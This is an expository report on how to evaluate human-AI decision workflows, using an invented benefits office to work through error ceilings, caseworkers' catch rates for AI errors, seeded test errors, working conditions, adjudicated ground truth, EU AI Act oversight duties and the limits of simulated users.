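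Many studies instead ask participants how much they trust the AI. Lee cites several experiments in which reported trust matched behaviour only weakly. People may follow a system they say they distrust when they are short of time or think their employer expects it, and those who say they trust it may ignore it on the cases that matter most. Even honest, accurate answers would not show whether a caseworker rejected the recommendations that were wrong, which is what protects claimants. Questionnaires are still useful for things that logs capture poorly, such as mental effort and a sense of control, both of which Kulveit and colleagues measure.

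Self-reports are also more convincing when logs support them. *CentaurEval* (2025) is a coding benchmark with human-only, AI-only and combined settings. Twelve of the 15 best performers said they had relied on the AI for high-level thinking, and experts who read the logs found the same pattern.

### One score or separate thresholds

With several measures in hand, the office could combine them into a single score. Waggoner (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Adaptive Utility-Weighted Benchmarking*, proposes taking the weights from the people a system affects. His method borrows conjoint analysis from market research. Respondents judge hypothetical packages of results, such as fewer errors with slower answers, and the analyst infers how much each result matters to them. The analyst turns these preferences into weights, combines the weights of different groups, and computes

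B = Σ w_k M_k

where M_k is the result on measure k and w_k is its weight. (The full version also lets measures influence one another.) The framework is theoretical, and Waggoner wrote it for benchmarks of models, but the sum works equally well for a workflow.

Suppose the office tries two ways of reviewing files with the same AI. In one, caseworkers check each file carefully. In the other, they check quickly, so more claimants get a decision within a week.

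| Measure | Weight | Careful review | Quick review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible claims decided correctly | 0.4 | 98.5% | 97.0% |
| Catch rate | 0.2 | 80% | 50% |
| Denials that cite evidence | 0.2 | 96% | 99% |
| Claims decided within a week | 0.2 | 60% | 95% |
| Weighted score | | 86.6 | 87.6 |

Quick review has the best weighted score, although it wrongly denies 3% of eligible claims. Under separate thresholds, it fails because it exceeds the 2% ceiling for wrongful denials, and only careful review can pass.

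A defender of weighting would reply that the score is badly built. Quick review doubles wrongful denials from 1.5% to 3%, but this lowers its score by only 0.6 points because a change of 1.5 percentage points is small on a scale from 0 to 100. If the office gave 100 points for no wrongful denials and 0 points for a rate of 5%, careful review would score 75.2 and quick review 64.8. Conjoint analysis helps because respondents can compare realistic results, such as wrongful denial rates of 1% and 3%, rather than rate the importance of "accuracy" in the abstract.

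Weighting has other advantages over a threshold. A 2% threshold treats 0.1% and 1.99% as equally good but fails 2.01%. It also hides the trade-offs made in choosing it, whereas weights make them explicit, so claimants can object to them.

However, even with well-chosen weights, a large enough gain in speed can offset any number of wrongful denials. Faster decisions mostly help people other than those who lose their benefit, and a claimant who can't pay the rent is no better off because others got answers sooner. Separate thresholds for each measure prevent this trade-off and make it harder for a supplier to raise its result by working on whichever measure is easiest to improve.

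For consequential uses, this is a good reason to use separate thresholds to decide which workflows pass, as the working definition of "admissible" does. A weighted score can then rank those that pass. Stakeholders' stated trade-offs can also help set the thresholds.

### Steps and completed cases

The office must also specify whether a requirement applies to each step or to the whole case. If each claim goes through five checks and 80% of all checks succeed, the share of claims with no failures can be anywhere from 0% to 80%. It is 0% if every claim fails exactly one check, and 80% if a fifth of the claims fail all five.

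*The Last Human Gate* (Canale, 2026) measured this gap with AI agents that reviewed 300 synthetic company projects. Each project went through five or six reviews ("gates") covering matters such as security, procurement and contracts. To succeed at a gate, an agent had to get the decision, findings, actions and authorisation right and quote its evidence properly. A project succeeded only if every gate did.

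| Model | Right decision at a gate | Full success at a gate | Full success on a project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100% | 95.0% | 76.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 98.1% | 83.3% | 42.3% |
| DeepSeek v4.1 Flash | 95.2% | 74.2% | 24.7% |

GPT-5.6 Luna made the right decision at 98% of gates, but fewer than half of its projects were free of failures. If the failures had been independent, only about 36% of projects would have been failure-free, so the failures were somewhat concentrated in particular projects. Canale warns against estimating project success by multiplying gate rates, because this assumes that failures are independent.

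No people took part, and a single program supplied the projects, the rules and the reference answers. The percentages are therefore weak evidence about real offices, but the gap between steps and cases would arise in any process with several stages. The gap can also reverse when a later reviewer corrects an earlier mistake. The safest approach for the benefits office is to apply its ceiling to the final decision on each claim and use step results only to find where errors come from.

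### Four comparators

The 2% ceiling is an absolute limit. Evaluators can also compare a workflow with people working alone, the AI alone or present practice. Present practice often differs from people working alone, because an organisation may already use other software or a second reviewer. Suppose the office gets the following results.

| Arrangement | Eligible claims wrongly denied |
|---|---|
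| AI alone | 5.0% |
| Caseworkers alone | 4.0% |
| Present practice (caseworkers, with a supervisor rereading some denials) | 3.5% |
| Caseworkers with AI, catching half its errors | 3.0% |
| Absolute limit | 2.0% |

The new workflow beats all three of the other arrangements but still breaches the limit. Rejecting it would leave claimants with something worse, but present practice breaches the limit too, so an office that applies its limit consistently has to fix or replace both. If it applied the limit only to arrangements with AI, it would be holding them to a stricter standard than its staff, and it should at least say so. If the only test were a comparison with present practice, an office that made terrible decisions could approve almost anything.

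Comparisons are still needed to find out what the AI contributes. Kulveit and colleagues propose a first benchmark in software engineering with four arms. In three arms, participants would resolve real issues from open-source projects, working alone, with an AI in real time, or with an AI that works asynchronously. In the fourth, the AI would work alone. Evaluators would record how many issues each arm resolved, code quality, the time taken, and whether people were right to accept or override the AI's suggestions.

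At the benefits office, the real-time arm might let caseworkers ask the AI questions as they read a file, while the asynchronous arm would give them a finished draft to review. The office would also need a fifth arm in which caseworkers work as they do now. The design is still a proposal, and any results from programmers would not transfer to caseworkers.

To compare arms fairly, evaluators also have to account for the resources that each one uses. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI should not be an imitation game* describes "centaur evaluations", named after the half-human creature of Greek myth, in which a person and an AI solve a task through a specified interface and scoring rule. It expresses performance as

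Y = f(K, L)

where K is the computing budget and L is the number of minutes of human time. People alone score f(0, L), the AI alone scores f(K, 0), and the difference between either baseline and f(K, L) is the *uplift*. The slope ∂f/∂L shows how much one more minute of human time improves the result.

Suppose that, with the office's AI, caseworkers correctly decide 97.0% of eligible claims in 5 minutes each, 98.5% in 10 minutes and 98.7% in 20 minutes. The second five minutes add 0.3 percentage points per minute, but the next ten add only 0.02 per minute. The workflow meets the error ceiling at ten minutes and fails at five, so managers who want faster decisions can see how many more eligible claims would be decided wrongly.

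The function values every minute equally, though a minute at the end of a long shift may be worth much less than one in the morning. L also has to include all the human work. Canale gives a hypothetical example in which people handle only 20% of cases, but these take twice as long as average, so they account for 40% of the original hours. If working from the AI's output makes people 50% slower, these cases take 60% of the original hours. An evaluator who counted only the time spent on routine cases would miss those hours.

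### Complementarity

Researchers often treat *complementarity*, in which a person and an AI do better together than either does alone, as the goal of human–AI work. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, define it as

L_HAI < min(L_H, L_AI)

where the three terms are the losses (here, error rates) of the pair, the human and the AI on the same cases. They point out that an unskilled person and an inaccurate AI can meet this condition merely by being less bad together. The workflow that wrongly denies 3% of eligible claims does so, since the caseworkers alone deny 4% and the AI denies 5%, but it is inadmissible. Ferrario and colleagues add that an overall gain can hide worse results for a subgroup, and that the definition takes no account of the size of the gain or the effort it costs. Complementarity is therefore not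 sufficient for a pass.

If someone other than the AI must answer for each decision, a workflow that meets every requirement should not be rejected for doing worse than the AI alone. When the AI is very accurate, human review can add more errors than it removes and still keep the total below the maximum allowed. Suppose the AI wrongly recommends denying 1% of eligible claims. If caseworkers catch 80% of these errors but override 1.3% of the correct recommendations, the workflow wrongly denies about 1.5% of eligible claims.

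A complementarity requirement would also become harder to meet as models improve. The meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone also found that human–AI combinations tended to lose performance where the AI was better than people and to gain where it was not, a result that Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) highlight in *Humanwashing*. Ferrario and colleagues would keep complementarity as one piece of evidence that a process is reliable, which seems about right.

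### The office's three requirements

The ceiling on wrongful denials also implies the minimum catch rate of about 70% mentioned earlier. For the exact figure, the office puts its AI's 5% error rate and its caseworkers' 0.5% override rate into the error-rate formula:

0.05(1 − c) + 0.95 × 0.005 ≤ 0.02

The overrides use up 0.475 percentage points of the 2%, which leaves 1.525 points for errors that caseworkers miss. The AI errs on 5% of claims, so caseworkers may miss at most 1.525/5, or 30.5%, of its errors. They must catch at least 69.5%, which the office rounds up to 70%.

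The floor depends on the other two rates. If caseworkers never overrode a correct recommendation, catching 60% of the AI's errors would be enough, but if they overrode 1% of correct recommendations, they would need to catch 79%. A separate floor of 70% tests how well caseworkers catch errors, which the wrongful denial rate alone does not show. With an AI that errs on only 3% of eligible claims, caseworkers who catch 60% of its errors would keep wrongful denials at about 1.7%. That meets the ceiling but leaves little protection if the AI gets worse. However, the floor can reject a workflow that currently serves claimants well enough, so the office should adopt it only if it wants working oversight as well as good results.

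Third, at least 95% of denials must cite supporting evidence in the file. A claimant can't effectively challenge a denial that cites no evidence, even if the denial is correct.

| Requirement | Share to compute | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful denials | Eligible claims denied, out of all eligible claims | At most 2% |
| Catch rate | Wrong recommendations to deny that caseworkers correct, out of all such recommendations | At least 70% |
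| Evidence | Denials citing evidence in the file that supports them, out of all denials | At least 95% |

Canale's results depend heavily on what counts as a citation. Gemini made the right decision at every gate, and all 85 of its failures came from how it presented evidence. When Canale accepted quotations that differed only in field order or number format, Gemini's success rate on whole projects rose from 76.9% to 95.0%, which suggests the original scoring was too strict about form. Checking only that a quotation is authentic would be too lenient, because some authentic quotations left out the fact that mattered. The office should accept any clear reference to a document in the file, and have someone check that the document supports the reason for the denial.

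An office that granted every claim would easily meet the first two requirements, and it could not fail the third because it would have no denials. A real office would therefore also need a limit on wrongful grants, which the example omits to keep the arithmetic short.

### Who sets the thresholds

Evaluators can calculate the 70% floor, but the 2% ceiling is a judgement about how many eligible people may lose income by mistake. Whoever is legally responsible for the decisions should set the ceiling, preferably after hearing from claimants. The AI's supplier has an interest in a looser limit. Even after surveying everyone affected, someone still has to decide how much each group's preferences count, as in Waggoner's framework.

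Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires designers of high-risk systems to make effective human oversight possible, but it sets no error rate or catch rate for a workflow to meet. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, interpret its output, override it and stop it. Oversight measures must be proportionate to the risk. The most specific rule covers certain biometric identification systems, where at least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

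These duties do not yet apply because the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation that entered into force in July 2026, postponed them. According to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the duties for systems listed in Annex III of the Act now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, includes access to essential services in this group, so an AI that recommends decisions on benefits probably belongs to it. For high-risk AI built into regulated products, they start on 2 August 2028.

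It is also unclear how to test compliance. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) contrasts checklists with experiments. A checklist might cover whether the overseer has had training, knows about over-reliance and has a stop button. It is easy to apply, but a caseworker could satisfy every item and still accept most of the AI's errors. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) translates Article 14 into checks of this type, such as whether an operator can take control at any time and whether the system keeps an audit trail.

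In an experiment, overseers would work with the system for a set period while evaluators recorded whether the overseers noticed its errors and overrode them correctly. The office's catch rate measures this. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, judge oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. They describe three increasingly demanding ways to do this: taking over when the AI fails, detecting its errors, and relying on it so well that the human and AI together can outperform either alone. The 70% floor is a requirement for the second, detecting errors.

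Langer and colleagues accept that experiments are expensive, need specialist skills and may not transfer between settings. They suggest using a checklist first, then an experiment where the checklist leaves doubt. For consequential uses this seems to rely too much on checklists, because whether people catch errors is in doubt from the start. They also warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, and an organisation could justify its oversight after the fact. Wilson and colleagues see a similar incentive in EU data protection law, where some rights apply only to decisions based solely on automated processing. An organisation can avoid the corresponding duties by adding a person, even if that person changes nothing.

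Some legal aims lack an agreed right answer to test against. The office can establish beforehand whether a claim is eligible and count the errors that caseworkers miss. Fairness is harder to test because it has several definitions, and no system can satisfy them all at once. The office would have to choose one before setting a threshold.

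## How should test cases and working conditions be chosen?

Whether the benefits office's workflow meets its three requirements depends partly on which claims go into the test. *There is no free benchmark*, a July 2026 article on legal AI by Guha, Zhang and colleagues, describes a dispute over test results. Academic researchers found that a legal research tool from Thomson Reuters made things up in 33% of their test queries. The company responded that its internal tests showed an error rate of 10%. The two sides may have asked the tool different questions, but outsiders can't tell without knowing how the company built its test. Before seeing any results, the office should write down how it will choose its cases, to avoid a similar dispute.

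### From the intended use to a set of scenarios

The office in the invented example starts with the intended use. Caseworkers decide new housing claims in about ten minutes each, with the AI's recommendation on screen. The office excludes appeals, suspected fraud and files with foreign-language documents from the test. These exclusions are legitimate only if staff also keep such claims out of the workflow after deployment. If one file in ten contains an untranslated document and nobody diverts it, the test is easier than the real work.

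Next, the office lists the harms that the workflow could cause and the step at which each could arise. Makers of medical devices already do this for the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Fiala and Maiorana (2026), in *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions, Final Guidance*, a presentation by two FDA staff, show the table they use. Each row starts with something the user has to do and the ways of getting it wrong. It then gives the resulting hazard, the harm and its severity, the measures that control the risk, and the test scenario that checks whether those measures work. A shortened version for the benefits office might look like this:

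| Step | What could go wrong | Harm | Scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the file | The caseworker misses a payslip that the AI also missed | An eligible claimant loses income | The payslip is on the last page of a long file, and the AI recommends denial |
| Weighing the recommendation | The caseworker accepts a wrong denial because the explanation sounds convincing | An eligible claimant loses income | The AI cites a real document but misreads it |
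| Asking a supervisor | The caseworker decides a doubtful claim alone because the queue is long | A wrong denial stands | A borderline claim arrives late in the day, while the supervisor is in a meeting |
| Writing the denial | The caseworker copies a reason that the file does not support | The claimant cannot challenge the decision effectively | The denial is correct, but the AI's draft cites the wrong document |

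The FDA calls a task *critical* if doing it wrongly, or not doing it, could cause serious harm. It ranks these tasks by the severity of the harm rather than its probability, because manufacturers can rarely estimate how often users will make a mistake and can't foresee some mistakes until they watch people use the device. The office has the same problem, so it should watch caseworkers at work and read past complaints and successful appeals before it finalises the table. It should also keep a serious harm on the list even if everyone thinks it unlikely.

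### What counts as failure in medicine and defence

The most developed version of this procedure is in FDA's *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016), which is guidance, not law. It recommends that manufacturers show that the intended users can operate the finished device under realistic conditions without serious use errors. Participants perform every critical task, and the manufacturer recruits at least 15 people from each distinct group of users. Groups are distinct if they do different tasks or differ in ways likely to affect how they use the device. At the benefits office, new caseworkers, experienced caseworkers and supervisors who sign off denials would probably count as separate groups. The manufacturer's employees should not normally take part, so the office would normally exclude the AI supplier's staff.

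Testers define success on each task beforehand, observe what participants do and then interview them. Interviews can't replace observation, because a person may make several errors without noticing any. Testers also record *close calls*, in which someone makes a potentially harmful mistake but recovers in time.

The FDA sets no permitted error rate. If a serious use error occurs and a better design could prevent it or make it less likely, the result is unacceptable. Promising to fix the problem in the next version doesn't make it acceptable. Nor does promising more training or clearer instructions, unless the manufacturer has data showing that they work. The manufacturer may leave a serious risk in place only if reducing it further is impracticable and the device's benefits outweigh the risk.

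This is a different kind of standard from the office's 2% ceiling, and the office could use both. Fifteen people are too few to estimate an error rate precisely, but they may be enough to reveal that the screen hides the date on which a document arrived. A workflow that meets the ceiling could still have a flaw that causes some claimants to lose their benefit and would be cheap to fix.

FDA published a revised edition, *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2026), in August. The consultancy Emergo by UL says in *FDA Updates Landmark Human Factors Guidance for Medical Devices* (2026) that the changes are mainly to terms and documentation and that the core expectations for testing remain the same.

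The FDA's approach leaves a gap for AI because it concentrates on the user interface. In one of Fiala and Maiorana's examples, a manufacturer changes the algorithm in software that detects gastrointestinal lesions but does not have to submit new human factors test data, because the interface stays the same. But the new algorithm may make mistakes that doctors find harder to catch, or so few mistakes that doctors stop looking for them. So the office should base scenarios on the AI's errors as well as on the user interface.

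The US Defense Department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) has had a separate framework since 2024 for testing how people and AI-enabled systems work together. The department's 2025 guidebook, *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems*, lists human-systems integration, calibrated trust, emergent behaviour and human-machine teaming among the areas to test during development.

A tester has to turn such terms into tests that a workflow can fail. Trust is calibrated if people rely on a system more where it is more reliable. For the office, one sign of failure would be caseworkers accepting wrong recommendations about as often as correct ones, which gives a reliance slope close to zero. Another would be caseworkers trusting the AI as much on a type of claim it often gets wrong as on simple claims.

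### Routine cases, rare cases and a held-out set

Most test cases should be ordinary claims. Staff who pick files by hand will tend to choose tidy ones, so the office needs a written selection rule that leaves no room for discretion. For example, the rule could be to take every twentieth housing claim that arrived between January and June, except those covered by a stated exclusion. A sample of appealed claims would miss every wrongful denial that nobody challenged, and people who appeal may differ from those who don't, though appealed claims do have the advantage that a tribunal has already considered them carefully.

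The office is better placed to do this than its supplier, which often can't see how clients use the product. Suppliers also have an incentive to choose easy cases. Guha and colleagues cite Paxton AI, a company that advertised more than 94% accuracy at telling whether one legal case had explicitly overruled another. Even very simple models that only look at which words appear get almost all of the answers right on this task.

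An ordinary sample of claims will contain few rare and difficult ones, so the office should add more and record how many it adds. For example, if 5% of eligible claimants have irregular incomes, the office might make them a quarter of the eligible claims in its test.

| | Share of real eligible claims | Eligible claims in the test | Wrongly denied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular income | 95% | 300 | 3 (1%) |
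| Irregular income | 5% | 100 | 12 (12%) |

Caseworkers wrongly deny 15 of the 400 claims, or 3.75%, which is above the ceiling. This overstates the error rate expected in practice because the test contains five times the real share of irregular incomes. Weighting each group's error rate by its real share gives 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 12%, or about 1.6%, which is below the ceiling. The office could not make this correction without knowing the real shares.

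The weighted figure doesn't show that claimants with irregular incomes face a 12% risk, so the office should report each group separately. In a medical example from Guha and colleagues, a model for detecting collapsed lungs on chest X-rays scored 0.87, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It scored only 0.77 for patients without a chest drain, whose collapsed lungs were still untreated. If the office considers a high error rate in a small group unacceptable, it needs to set a separate ceiling for that group before the test.

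Finally, the office should keep some cases secret. Once a test set is public, developers may train on it, deliberately or by accident, and a good score may then reflect memorized answers. NIST avoids this in its long-running tests of facial recognition by using private data. In a test with people, the office also has to keep the cases from anyone who trains the caseworkers or adjusts the interface. It should not give caseworkers claims that they originally decided. The office can publish a few sample claims to show what the test is like, though outsiders will be able to check less than if it published them all.

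### Where seeded errors come from

If an AI wrongly recommends denying 5% of eligible claims, a caseworker who decides 40 eligible claims will see only about two of these errors. Testers can learn more from each participant by adding *seeded errors*, wrong AI outputs that they put in the test on purpose.

Airport security uses a similar method called threat image projection. Software inserts a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag to test whether screeners detect threats during ordinary work. It then tells the screener that the threat was artificial, so the method also serves as training. Missing an artificial threat harms nobody, but a wrong denial planted in a live claim could leave the claimant unable to pay rent. If the office seeds errors into live work, someone therefore has to intercept them before the decisions go out. Using past claims avoids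 this risk.

The best source of seeded errors is the AI itself. The office can run the exact version it plans to use on past claims with known answers and collect the wrong recommendations. Running it on 4,000 eligible claims would yield about 200. If that is too few, testers can alter real files, for instance by moving a payslip or adding a second employer, until the AI makes a mistake on its own. Errors written by hand are the weakest option, because a tester in a hurry may write something obviously odd, whereas a language model's explanations are usually as fluent for wrong recommendations as for correct ones.

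Seeded errors also need to match the mix of the AI's real errors. Suppose those errors fall into the following types.

| Type of error | Share of the AI's real errors | Caseworkers catch |
|---|---|---|
| Misreads an income figure | 60% | 90% |
| Overlooks a document | 30% | 80% |
| Applies the wrong rule | 10% | 30% |

With the real mix of error types, the catch rate is 81%. If testers seed equal numbers of each type, it falls to 67%, below the 70% floor. If they seed only misread figures, which are the easiest to make up, it rises to 90%. The office can weight the results by type, as it did with irregular incomes, but only if it knows the real mix. It can also ask caseworkers outside the test to pick out the seeded errors from among genuine ones. If they do better than chance, participants may also be able to tell which errors are seeded.

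The test also needs ineligible claims in realistic numbers. If every claim were eligible, every recommendation to deny would be wrong, and caseworkers could soon learn to reject all such recommendations. The ineligible claims need to include some that the AI wrongly recommends granting, because otherwise caseworkers may learn that only recommendations to deny need checking.

### How often errors should appear

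Experiments on visual search suggest that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, asked people to look for tools in cluttered images. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

Experts at work show a similar pattern. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening over nine months, too slowly to noticeably change how often the radiologists saw cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of these cancers. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a test session, where half the cases had cancer, and missed 12%. Frequency may not explain the whole difference, since radiologists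 may also try harder in a test session, but a benchmark would have both the higher frequency and the test setting.

By contrast, Gur and colleagues (2003), in *Prevalence Effect in a Laboratory Environment*, varied the prevalence of abnormalities in chest images from 2% to 28% and found no significant effect on readers' accuracy. They measured how well readers could tell abnormal images from normal ones across all possible levels of caution. If rare targets mainly make people less willing to report a problem, that measure would barely change even though people missed more. The office needs to know how many errors its caseworkers correct in practice, so a change in their willingness to report problems matters as much as a change in their ability to detect them.

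These experiments suggest that catch rates will probably fall as errors become rarer, but they don't show by how much. None of them involved people reading files with an AI's advice.

A caseworker might check less when errors are rare. At ten minutes a claim, an error in one eligible claim out of five comes up about every 50 minutes, which regularly reminds the caseworker that checking is useful. At one in twenty, the caseworker spends more than three hours on eligible claims between errors. Most checks find nothing, and skipping a few has no visible consequences.

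The contrast is sharper for a caseworker who concentrates on recommended denials. Suppose 800 of every 1,000 claims are eligible, and the AI correctly recommends denying the other 200. If it also wrongly recommends denying one eligible claim in twenty, that adds 40 denials, so one recommended denial in six is wrong. If testers raise the error rate to one eligible claim in five, 160 of the 360 recommended denials (44%) are wrong, which is enough to make a caseworker doubt the AI.

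Suppose caseworkers catch 80% of errors in a test where the AI gets one in five eligible claims wrong. The office puts this catch rate into its formula with the AI's real error rate of 5%, estimates wrongful denials at about 1.5% and approves the workflow. If caseworkers catch only 60% when errors are as rare as they are in real use, wrongful denials are about 2.5%. That is above the ceiling, and the catch rate is below the 70% floor. Weighting can't fix this, because it corrects for the mix of cases and not for a change in how people behave. The override rate may also be wrong, since caseworkers made suspicious by frequent errors in the test are likely to reject more correct recommendations.

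The safest solution is to show errors at their real rate. However, 100 errors would then require 2,000 eligible claims instead of 500, and a reliable verdict may need more than 100 errors. A design that needs fewer claims randomly assigns some caseworkers to the real rate and others to a higher one. If both groups catch about the same share of errors, the office has some reason to use the larger pool of errors. If they don't, it should base its verdict on the results at the real rate. In both designs, errors should appear at irregular intervals, with some long stretches without any.

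The office could also keep seeding errors after deployment, as airports do, so that caseworkers always have something to find. This might well keep them alert, but the seeding would then be part of the workflow being tested, and a pass would not apply to an office that later stopped seeding errors.

### Working conditions

The effect of error frequency on how well people catch errors depends on their workload. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, had people supervise an automated engine monitor in a flight simulation while they also steered and managed fuel. They caught about a third of the automation's failures when its reliability stayed constant, whether high or low, and 82% when its reliability kept changing. When watching the monitor was their only task, people caught nearly all the failures. A caseworker who only reviews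 recommendations in a quiet room may likewise perform far better than one who is also answering the phone.

Testers should reproduce normal working conditions as closely as they can. If caseworkers normally get ten minutes per claim, a queue of forty and a phone call every half hour, participants should too. The FDA recommends adding distractions and competing tasks wherever they might affect how people use a device. It also rules out asking participants to think aloud during validation, because people don't normally work that way. Having to explain each decision could easily make a caseworker more careful.

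The FDA considers a validation test invalid if participants were trained differently from real users. It also wants some time to pass between training and testing, because people forget. An hour may be enough, but the gap should be a day or more if forgetting is a risk. In the benefits office, a training session about over-reliance on the morning of the test would inflate the catch rate, unless caseworkers also had one every morning in their normal work.

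Experience with the particular AI also matters. Someone using it for the first time may check everything out of caution or accept everything out of confusion, and either habit may fade. The FDA similarly says that only the first attempt is relevant when testing an emergency defibrillator, because a real user won't get a second, but that frequently used devices may need several attempts. Caseworkers would use the AI every day, so at least some participants should have worked with it for several weeks before the test.

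Incentives and access to a supervisor should match those at work. If the office judges caseworkers by how many claims they close, then paying test participants for correct answers tests a different workflow. A supervisor might answer within a minute in a test but take until the next day in the office, where caseworkers eventually stop asking. The FDA allows a telephone helpline in a test if users would have one in practice, but the person answering must not be in the room or guide participants through the tasks. Likewise, the office's supervisor should be as busy as usual and not know which claims contain seeded errors.

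People usually take more care when they know they are being tested, but the office can't ethically hide the test altogether. It can tell caseworkers that some claims over the coming months will be part of a test without saying which, as long as it explains afterwards what it did. If it has to use a separate session, it can compare behaviour there with the logs of ordinary work. If caseworkers open every document and spend 14 minutes on a claim in the session, but open half the documents and spend nine minutes at their desks, the session doesn't reflect how they normally work.

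The office can't test every combination of working conditions. Time, workload, interruptions, training, experience, incentives, awareness of the test and access to a supervisor would produce 256 combinations (2⁸) even with only two levels each. It makes more sense to keep most of these at their usual level and vary the one or two highlighted in the table of harms, for example by testing a long queue with no supervisor available.

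### Who decides the correct answer

Measuring the catch rate and the rate of wrongful denials requires knowing which claimants are eligible. Having several experienced adjudicators decide each claim is a better way to establish this than using the office's past decisions, which contain the errors that the test is meant to measure. Each adjudicator works without seeing the AI's recommendation, the original decision or the other adjudicators' answers.

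Guha and colleagues explain why testing AI is harder in law than in medicine. A chest X-ray that shows pneumonia in Palo Alto also shows it in Tuscaloosa, but the correct answer to a question about eviction can differ between neighbouring counties and can change when a legislature or court changes the law. A thorough test of a legal AI might therefore have to cover every county every year. The benefits office should record the date and the version of the rules that each answer relies on, and recheck the answers whenever the rules change.

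Experts also disagree about quality. Whether a legal brief is persuasive may depend on the judge, so Guha and colleagues recommend using more annotators to average out individual preferences. This works well for matters of degree, such as how clearly a denial explains its reasons, but less well for eligibility. If two adjudicators grant a claim and a third denies it, the third may have overlooked a document, which a short discussion would clear up. But the rule may be ambiguous, and then a larger panel would only show how many adjudicators favor each reading.

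Disputed claims should stay in the test because they are often the ones on which caseworkers most need help. Suppose adjudicators agree that 360 claims are eligible but can't agree on another 40. Caseworkers deny six of the agreed claims and 12 of the disputed ones. Without the disputed claims, the rate of wrongful denial is 1.7%, which passes. If all 40 were eligible, it would be 4.5%. The office should report both figures, because whether the result passes depends on a legal question that can't be settled by testing caseworkers. It could also treat disputed claims as a separate scenario in which the right response is to send the claim to a supervisor.

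### Real work or a purpose-built task

Benchmark designers can avoid disputes about the correct answer by inventing a task that has only one. *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) uses such a task to study how a person and an AI reach a shared understanding. One partner, the Helper, sees a pattern of four tiles. The other, the Worker, has 24 tiles, many of them similar, and must recreate the pattern from the Helper's written instructions. A pair succeeds only if the final pattern matches exactly. In half the pairs, the Helper could also see the Worker's board.

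Forty people recruited online each worked with GPT-4.1, half as Helper and half as Worker. After a practice round, they solved four puzzles that reused the same tiles, so that partners could develop shorthand. Pairs with a shared view solved significantly more puzzles than pairs without one, but neither group became more accurate from one puzzle to the next. In earlier research, human pairs without a shared view made up for it by talking more. The human–AI pairs without a shared view did not use more words, and they asked for clarification and corrected misunderstandings less often than those with one. When one person asked whether a tile was in the right place, the AI replied that it couldn't see the board and moved on to the next instruction.

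A purpose-built task makes this kind of comparison easy because only the view changes, the correct answers are not in dispute, and a session takes about half an hour. With real claims, it would be much harder to tell whether a mistake came from the missing view, an ambiguous rule or an unusual file.

But an artificial task can also create behaviour that does not occur elsewhere. Some participants began to refer to tiles by identification numbers they had learned from the AI, which had the numbers only because the software used them to move the tiles. Each combination of role and view had only ten participants, and they had little at stake. Poelitz and colleagues limit their findings to GPT-4.1.

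The benefits office could run a cheap experiment, modelled on the puzzle, to decide whether caseworkers should see which documents the AI has read. It could write a short rulebook for a fictional benefit, so that every claim has one correct answer, and compare a screen that lists those documents with one that doesn't. It could not use the same task to test the 70% floor, because catching the AI's real errors depends on knowing the real rules, on habits formed over months with the same system, and on how many claims are still waiting late in the day.

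## Can simulated people stand in for real participants?

The benefits office has to take caseworkers off live claims to test its workflow with people, and must do so again for every new screen or model it tries. Developers of conversational AI often avoid this by using a *simulated user*, a language model that plays the human's part.

To simulate a user, the tester gives a language model a role, some private facts and a goal. In a customer service test, for example, the model might play someone who has ordered boots, knows the order number and wants a refund but would accept an exchange. It writes an opening message, the system under test replies, and they take turns until the simulated user ends the conversation or reaches a limit. A program then checks the outcome, often by comparing a database with its correct final state, or another language model grades the transcript. *Open Benchmark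 of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) gives each simulated user a persona and a hidden goal, and keeps the simulator's model, prompts and settings the same for every system under test. To simulate a caseworker, the tester would give the model the claim file, the rules and the AI's recommendation, and require it to grant or deny the claim.

The main attraction of simulation is its low cost. For *SimulatorArena*, Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) spent about $10,000 collecting 909 conversations between 107 people and nine AI assistants, and they report that simulation costs less than 3% as much as human evaluation. The office could also run thousands of claims overnight and repeat the run with the same simulated staff after every change, whereas a second human study would have either different participants or ones who remember the first.

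### Average scores

Simulated users usually make a system look better than it is. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested the same AI agent on 165 customer service tasks from τ-bench, with the same scoring but different customers. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks when the customers were 451 people recruited online. It did better with most general-purpose language models as customers, succeeding in up to 77.8% of tasks. If a simulation inflated the office's catch rate by the same 14 points, a true rate of 60% would appear as 74%, above the 70% floor. In the health trial by Bean and colleagues, simulated patients also did better than real ones, so a trial with only simulated patients would have overstated how well real patients do.

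The office can't correct for the bias by simply subtracting 14 points, because the bias depends on the simulator. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) ran one agent on τ-bench's 115 retail tasks with different models simulating the customer. The agent's success rate was 67.0% when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Sonnet 4.5 did.

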